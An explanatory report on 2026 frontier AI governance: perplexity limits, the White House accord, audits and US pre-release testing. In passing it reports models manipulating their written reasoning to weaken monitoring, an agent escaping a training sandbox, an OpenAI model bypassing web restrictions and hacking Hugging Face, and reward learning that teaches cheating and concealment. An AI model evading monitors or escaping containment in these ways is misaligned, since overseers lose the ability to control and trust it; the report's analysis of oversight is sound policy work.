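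Pachocki was especially worried about monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, and he conceded that this method was becoming less reliable. 虎嗅网 summarises his three reasons: models now mix their reasoning with conversation and tool use, they are getting better at manipulating what they write, and stronger pretraining lets them reason well without writing anything down. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The last reason may help explain why OpenAI later chose a measure of pretraining as its yardstick and monitorability as its first test, since better pretraining would make models harder to monitor.

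Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026). He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would be normal until developers had shared safety thresholds. An editors' note to the Chinese translation, 华侨网's *很不幸，我们造出了“异星心智”* (2026), stresses that this was his personal view and that OpenAI's policy had not changed. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human workday, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026).

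By the end of November, OpenAI had publicly backed the call for shared thresholds. Others had also taken up the idea by then. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, describes an "emerging push" at The Curve, an October conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders, for limits on how smart a model can be. An endorsement from OpenAI's chief executive carries more weight than a scientist's personal essay, but this one sets no particular limit.

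### What the June blueprint asks of auditors

OpenAI had already asked for binding rules in June, in a different form. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a US federal law that would turn the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into national requirements and override state laws on the same risks. The law would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

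Under the blueprint, large developers would hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, including how they implement their own safety frameworks and how their internal controls and governance work. The audits would follow common standards, so that one audit could serve several jurisdictions. Separately, organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess the most capable developers and report their findings to CAISI. The assessors would look first at progress towards recursive self-improvement, powerful internal deployments, model security and internal monitoring.

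These technical assessments would examine a company much more deeply than the blueprint's best-known requirement, the pre-release test. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

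Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that much of what the blueprint depends on does not exist, including agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control and an established pool of qualified auditors. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all use the term. Khan is most concerned that if Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI had working methods, the country could lose rules that are already in force and get nothing usable in return for years.

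Khan makes the familiar criticism that the developer picks and pays the auditor. She also objects that the auditor would test whether the company follows its own framework, not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. She suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator, who could check both. She also questions the need for private auditors. Governments certify private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do themselves, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government assessors might be ready sooner and would not depend on the companies for fees.

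Khan also worries about the missed-deadline rule, which would let models through just when CAISI was most overloaded. A draft House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for the agency, which has to compete with AI companies for staff. Khan would rather give it a limited extension than grant permission automatically. She accepts that there is some value in keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers, but notes that disclosure and later lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe.

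The blueprint's incident reporting rule has another gap. It covers safety incidents "involving deployed models" and unauthorised access to model weights. It might not cover an agent that escaped from a sandbox during training, even though OpenAI considered such an escape serious enough to pause work on its best models.

In June, OpenAI wanted a government body that would test models but could not stop them. Its position had changed by November, when it proposed that developers stop at agreed limits but did not say who would check. OpenAI has not proposed a law combining the two, which would be much stronger than either. In a 2023 post on the governance of superintelligence, it had already written that the most powerful systems needed strong public oversight and that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for the public to set their bounds.

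### How perplexity works

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that prediction is the source of modern AI's general ability and that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came, so a confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a surprise costs a lot. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

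perplexity = e^(average loss), where average loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a model reads "Once upon a time" as four tokens and gives them these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| upon | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| a | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| time | 0.90 | 0.105 |

The losses add up to about 4.816, or 1.204 per token, so the score is e^1.204, or about 3.33. This means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 3.33 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed score.

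A rival's model might split the same phrase into two tokens, "Once upon" and "a time", and give the whole phrase the same probability. Its total loss would also be 4.816, but dividing by two tokens instead of four gives an average loss of 2.408 and a perplexity of 11.1. The rival's model would seem much worse, even though both predict the phrase equally well. Dividing by the phrase's 16 characters instead removes the difference, since both models then have a loss of 0.301 per character.

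The choice of text matters as much as the unit. Computer code is repetitive and usually easier to predict than conversation, and a model can get a very low score on any text it saw in training. For a fair comparison, two developers would need a common unit, such as characters or bytes, and the same passages, which must be absent from both companies' training data. OpenAI measured its models on code from its private codebase, which keeps the test out of rivals' training data but also prevents rivals from running it.

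Pachocki published scores for models going back to GPT-3.5, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Cotra and Denain analysed 13 of the models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Average loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

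Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the figures but questions whether the units are comparable even across OpenAI's own models. The company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. He also reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts Ord is right.

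Perplexity is also a weak limit "relative to people" because no score on the scale corresponds to human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. Developers could agree on a score and still be surprised by what a model at that score can do. Khan had warned in June that whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement defines what counts as dangerous, and that companies would shape the rules by supplying the measurements. A perplexity limit would be an early case of this, since OpenAI would supply the measure, the test text and the scores.

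### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). As he describes the OpenAI plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

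Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, which companies rarely do. Nathan Calvin had earlier guessed that the unredacted version of METR's October report on Anthropic contained equivalent scores. If he was right, Anthropic kept this information from the public in the autumn and released it in December, after a rival had disclosed its own. The two companies still can't be ranked, because each measures loss on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, says that only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Even the slopes must be compared with care, since a company whose tokens are twice as long will show twice the loss per token and so a slope twice as steep.

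Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objections are to using it as a limit. The main one is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches models to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. oaoage gives figures from the post for loss and for AECI, an index of general capability:

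| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed on a limit of 0.89, it would have caught GPT-4.5 but missed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but rose from 130 to 140 on the index. Mowshowitz draws the same lesson from OpenAI's chart, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly despite almost three years of progress between them.

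The measures also disagree in 2026, but in the opposite direction. Loss has fallen much faster since February, while two capability indices have stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offered a hypothesis on 5 December to explain the gap, which is that models may differ in how much they benefit from producing many tokens. So a limit on loss alone would have been too loose when reasoning models arrived, and nobody yet knows whether it would be too strict now.

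Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure, because their training setup and the test's format both affect the score. Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but a developer near a limit would want its model to look weaker than it is. It could leave out training data that resembles the test while improving the model everywhere else. An auditor would need to choose the test text, run the model and make sure the company had no stronger one, which takes far more access than reading a published chart.

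The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Rewarding a model for results can teach it to cheat or hide what it is doing, which would damage the monitorability that the limit is meant to protect.

These are good objections to a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki's plan includes other measurements. Kaplan also wants several: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In September Anthropic had published a different set in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much of the company's research AI performs, how well staff oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Measures like these relate more directly to what people fear about internal systems,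 but they are harder to standardise than perplexity, which has an exact definition. Two companies may count "research performed by AI" quite differently.

Kaplan offered to share data and work with OpenAI on common measures, but he did not accept a limit. The exchange brought the two companies closer on disclosure, at some commercial cost to both. It did not test whether either would stop at a limit that a rival had helped to set.

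### When the two companies tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They used the companies' paid developer APIs, and each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests.

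OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini against attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. On some factual tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but got more wrong. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as the Claude models in most respects, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

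Both companies published unflattering findings about their own products, so rivals can evidently check each other without turning the results into advertising. But each designed its tests around its own models, which makes the comparisons uneven. Neither saw the other's unreleased models, training records or internal monitoring, and a company would probably not show these to its closest competitor. A mutual check on perplexity or internal use would need a third party that both companies trusted with their secrets.

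The access was also voluntary, and either company could withdraw it. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety tests.

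## The White House accord of September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each negotiated separate terms with the evaluators they gave access to. On 29 September 2026, they and four other companies signed a single text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each company promises to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump, who also signed it, called it "morally binding".

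### Four layers of controls

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
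2. A dedicated team. Staff check that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and see that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but the signers committed to them whether or not that happens.

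Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that the controls do not always work. For example, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had first bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

A company can also have a safety team and ignore it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts that The New York Times published a report on OpenAI while Altman was giving a speech on the day of the signing. According to the report, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A dedicated team would not have helped much if managers could ignore it. A board committee might have helped, because it would have heard from the team directly,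 but the four layers don't give the committee the power to stop a training run or a release.

### Who signed, and who stayed out

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House's later statements list Musk's company as SpaceX.

The accord was Zuckerberg's idea. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson and afterwards discussed principles with Huang, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. He circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and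 administration officials had also helped shape the wording.

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and something the whole industry could agree on. He had distanced Meta from calls to slow AI development, while Amodei had spent September making them. The accord does not address the speed of development, which any text that both men could sign had to leave out.

Amodei also called the accord "a start", but it fell well short of his request that month for governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

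OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Altman did not sign the accord himself, but he said in a television interview that day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI later presented its November pilot with four outside assessors as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord.

Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". Nvidia mainly sells the chips on which other companies train their models. An audit would probably be less of a burden to Nvidia than to its customers, but a law that slowed training could reduce its sales.

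The positions of Google and SpaceX are harder to establish. Neither Rugaber and colleagues nor Basu quotes Pichai or Musk on the accord, so their signatures are the main evidence of what the two companies will accept. Signing a voluntary text is weak evidence that a company would accept a binding one, particularly when the president was hosting the lunch and may have made it harder to refuse.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Press reports give no reason. The companies probably do not object to pledges in general, since both signed White House commitments in 2023. Two large developers could stay outside the accord without having to explain why.

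### Does it cover internal systems?

The phrase "during training and deployment" is the only wording in the four layers that concerns models inside the company. Training happens before release, so the controls must cover at least some unreleased models. The clause about hacking also supports a broad reading. Mascellino connects it to several incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached outside systems from company test environments. The clause would not cover these incidents if it applied only to products on sale.

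But the accord does not define "deployment". Suppose a company finishes training a model and lets its engineers use it for six weeks to write code, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Because the model is no longer in training, the controls must cover those six weeks only if "deployment" includes use by staff as well as offering the model to customers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act at least mention internal use.

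The audit is subject to the same uncertainty, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what they are intended to do. A company might monitor its training runs and its customers' use of its models, but not the agents that its own researchers run overnight. An auditor could truthfully report that every control was working, but the report would not cover those agents. The Illinois audit law has a similar weakness.

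The accord allows audits of internal systems but does not clearly require them. One company could give its auditor full access to these systems, another could deny access to most of them, and both could say they had complied.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The September text set no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published five deadlines that evening. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column of the table below shows what each one leaves open.

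| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, access and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor examines and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline may be |
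| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | What the minimum is, and whether all six companies share it |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord | What follows if the committee does not meet, or finds a violation |

A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so the company would still have complied if the audit took two years. The company also does not have to publish the auditor's report or a summary of it, whereas the Illinois law requires a redacted public copy. The roadmap is the only one of the five items that a company has to announce.

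The deadlines are also in an odd order, with the auditor due by the end of December and the minimum standards a month later. An auditor who started promptly might spend January without a finished standard to audit against. The White House called the standards "minimum internal standards", which suggests each company will write its own. The regular meetings could turn the six sets into a common one, but there is no deadline for that.

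The board meeting is the weakest commitment, because the companies only "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the statement from a Reuters report.

Missing any of the dates carries no penalty. On the day of the signing, Trump spoke of naming about ten people to a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". By December the task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was doing some of this work. It agreed the dates with the companies, but the commitments remained voluntary. The administration can put pressure on a company that ignores its commitments in other ways, but the accord does not tie any of these to a missed deadline.

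### Who counts as an auditor

The accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and that their customers and regulators would not know how far to trust the results.

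In Desai's example, a developer hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls. The firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, although the most serious risks were never in scope. The firm may even have helped design the controls it is judging. Desai also worries about what happens when an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability and the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow the assessment. The accord has a board committee to deal with findings, but the committee can act only on what the evaluator feels free to report.

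Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent checks on assessment quality, and a role for accreditation where appropriate. She is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so such rules would probably bring her firm business and shut out some of its competitors.

Her self-interest is a reason for caution about the remedy, but readers can confirm the gap by reading the accord. NetChoice, which opposes compulsory audits, and Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, have noticed the same gap.

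The accord's wording is broad enough that Accenture's five-year programme at Anthropic and Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI, both already under way, could plausibly count as partnering with an "external auditor or evaluator". Because the September text accepts an evaluator, a company could satisfy it by having an outsider test one model, without letting anyone examine how the company makes decisions. The December deadline refers only to an auditor, with no explanation of the difference.

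The companies could borrow some existing standards. Deutscher mentions a framework for AI audits from the start-up AIUC, which consulted AI companies and more than 250 executives from large American businesses. Desai reports that the American accountants' professional body now offers it together with an established type of security audit, and that the combination includes retesting AI agents every quarter. This helps a business decide whether an agent is safe to buy, but it would need many additions before the public could use it to judge whether a developer's unreleased models were under control.

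### The administration's case for self-policing

Trump's main argument was economic. He said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Spending on data centres had sped up the economy and lifted the stock market. He also presented AI as a race with China that would have no second place. He thought regulation was unnecessary because the companies "understand that they have to self-police". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

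Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation for now. An AI bill failed to advance in the Senate on the day of the signing. The accord also helped the administration politically. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, another Reuters report, describes growing pressure over rogue AI agents and a local backlash against data centres, five weeks before the midterm elections.

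The argument about China is a serious objection to rules that would slow training, but a much weaker one to audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost these companies very little. An audit could delay a launch if it found a problem, but the signers have already promised to fix whatever their auditors find. If they mean it, a law requiring the same four layers would add little to their costs. It would mainly add a penalty for breaking that promise, and it would apply to Microsoft and Amazon.

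There is a better case for voluntary commitments than the one Trump made. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, notes that such commitments let companies try different approaches, pursue goals other than reducing legal risk, and follow one set of practices across countries with different laws. The first advantage applies to AI audits, since nobody yet knows which methods work best. But outsiders can learn from six different experiments only if the companies publish the results.

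The same study lists the disadvantages. With no penalty, a company may decline to take part, claim to take part but do nothing, carry out only some of the measures, or carry them out in a way nobody can verify. Meanwhile, the public may believe the problem is being dealt with.

### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues studied the closest precedent for the accord, eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, research the risks to society,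 and use AI to help with major social problems.

The researchers, who presented their work at the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions each, and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

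The average company scored just over half. OpenAI scored highest and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The table lists scores for the companies that signed the 2026 accord or attended the lunch without signing. xAI does not appear because it did not sign in 2023.

| Company | All eight commitments | Protecting model weights | Signed the 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 66.7% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 66.7% | Yes |
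| Google | 76.7% | 33.3% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 66.7% | No |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 33.3% | No |
| Meta | 66.7% | 0% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 0% | Yes |

Companies did best where publishing information helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

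Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. This commitment explicitly covered unreleased models, so the worst results came on a promise about internal systems. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights well and keep quiet about how, because a detailed description would help a thief. But three companies published enough to meet two of the three security indicators, so total silence was not necessary.

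Companies averaged 34.4% on third-party reporting, and eight scored zero. This commitment covered bounties and prizes for outsiders who find flaws, which is much less demanding than an audit. The low score is more damaging than the one for security because a bounty works only if people know about it. If the researchers could not find a company's bounty programme, the outsiders it was meant for probably couldn't either.

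One indicator, similar to the accord's provision for a dedicated team, covered whether a company had empowered its trust and safety staff. To pass, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. Having a team is easy, but most companies had not published evidence that theirs had either the resources or the authority to act.

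The scores measure what companies disclosed better than what they did. The researchers used only what the companies had published, and seven of the eight commitments did not require them to publish anything, so some companies may have kept promises they never wrote about. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. For questions about a particular model, the researchers looked at each company's flagship and could not see the other models it was using in-house.

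The researchers also could not tell whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour. The six top scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, and may have done much the same without signing. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 44.6% for those that signed that September. The researchers suspect that the early signers' existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, the pledge attracted companies that already met much of it and did little to change the others.

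Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the kind of company that makes them, and let the public verify them, for instance through a report six months later on what each company had done. The accord is more precise, since it is fairly easy to tell whether a company has hired an auditor. It is no better fitted to each kind of company, because Nvidia has the same four layers to set up as OpenAI, although their businesses are very different. It does nothing to let the public verify the commitments. Anyone who repeats the study in 2027 should be able to count roadmaps and perhaps auditors, but will learn what the auditors found only if the companies publish it.

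## US government testing before release

The White House accord leaves each company to find its own auditor. The US government also tests frontier models itself, which avoids one objection to private audits, that developers pick and pay their own testers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government tests in 2024, when they could easily have declined. By the summer of 2026, it was much harder to tell how much choice any developer had.

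### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The Trump administration later renamed the institute CAISI and renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026.

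Under the May agreements, CAISI can test models before release, assess them again afterwards, and do related research. Developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions show testers what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, and they resemble the "helpful-only" versions that developers' staff often use in-house.

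The 2024 agreements were clearly voluntary, since other developers had none. The motives of the three companies that signed in May are less clear. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance for new models. The companies may have hoped that signing would make a compulsory system less likely. But they could have stayed out, as Meta did. In early July, The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) still described Meta as the last major holdout on pre-release security reviews.

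### The June order

The Trump administration took office promising to leave AI companies alone, but it changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. A draft executive order in May would have given the government access to a model up to 90 days before others received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump called off the signing because he feared the order would slow American AI development, and on 2 June he signed a version that limited the period to 30 days.

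*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". Through the framework, developers could ask whether a model under development was covered, give the government early access, and help it choose "trusted partners" to receive the model next.

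The 30-day window in the order comes before release to the trusted partners, not before public release, as press reports usually describe it. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that took part could wait much longer than a month to reach ordinary customers.

The order lets officials decide that a model is covered, but it does not specify what the developer must then show to pass or what happens if the tests go badly. It also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

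### Ninety minutes in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as Mythos. Three days later the Commerce Department issued a directive under export-control law and gave the company ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the secrecy of the government's AI rules. The directive covered Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. The government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

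Officials were concerned about a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, but Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the directive barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using the models. Anthropic cut off all its customers because such a rule was difficult to comply with. The government first let a group of undisclosed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's customers regained access on 1 July.

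The legal basis was doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export rules fit access to a model poorly. The Commerce Department might have had a firmer basis if it had listed model weights as a controlled item, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a controlled category for them.

Anthropic had been asking for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* acknowledged this but called the June action the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the release. The directive was binding, since Anthropic could not waive it, but no published standard existed that Anthropic could have met beforehand to avoid it.

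### The limits on GPT-5.6

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had tried to label it a "supply chain risk", so the June action might have continued that dispute. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) thought OpenAI's next release settled whether the government was singling Anthropic out.

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It said officials had asked for this. Altman called it "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company accepted the limits as the best way to get the model to more people, but said it did not believe the process should become the "long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI went ahead the next day.

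No public order required the limits on GPT-5.6. OpenAI could in principle have refused them, but two weeks earlier it had seen its closest rival lose its two best products in an afternoon.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks the US government is in effect licensing AI models. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) described a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covered, who had seen the rules, and whether they stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He makes the argument at more length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps amount to one, because the action against Anthropic serves as a threat to any developer that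 turns down a request.

Conner accepts that the government may have had good reason to act against Anthropic's models, and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model. He objects to a president having that power without public rules, mandatory disclosure or court review. A president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

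Some on the right agree about the licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme involuntary preapproval, and its author had predicted that outcome when Trump signed the order.

The administration denies Conner's claim. LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, quotes a White House spokeswoman who described the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The denial is accurate as a reading of the order, but it doesn't refute Conner, because the disclaimer covers only what one section authorises. A later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

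Just Security argued that courts would immediately stop any permit system without a basis in statute. That may be right about a formal requirement, but a court would have very little to strike down when a company agrees to an informal request. The test of whether the system is voluntary would be what happened to a developer that openly declined a review and released its model.

### The August framework

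Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios). On 4 August the White House went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But some of them felt that officials had given little guidance on how it would work, according to two people familiar with the meeting cited in *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Companies can fairly easily agree to a voluntary arrangement with so few details.

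Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mostly from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. Open models are exempt, although officials told the industry they might add them later. Several parts of the administration participate in each review.

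The companies' main worry about early access is presumably that their secrets will leak. The order required the framework to include terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The reported version requires high-security storage for the models and detailed logs of who opens them. Weapons inspectors call this kind of arrangement managed access, because it lets the inspector check a claim while the company protects unrelated secrets. If the reports are right, the companies got a fair amount of protection in return for a commitment they could withdraw.

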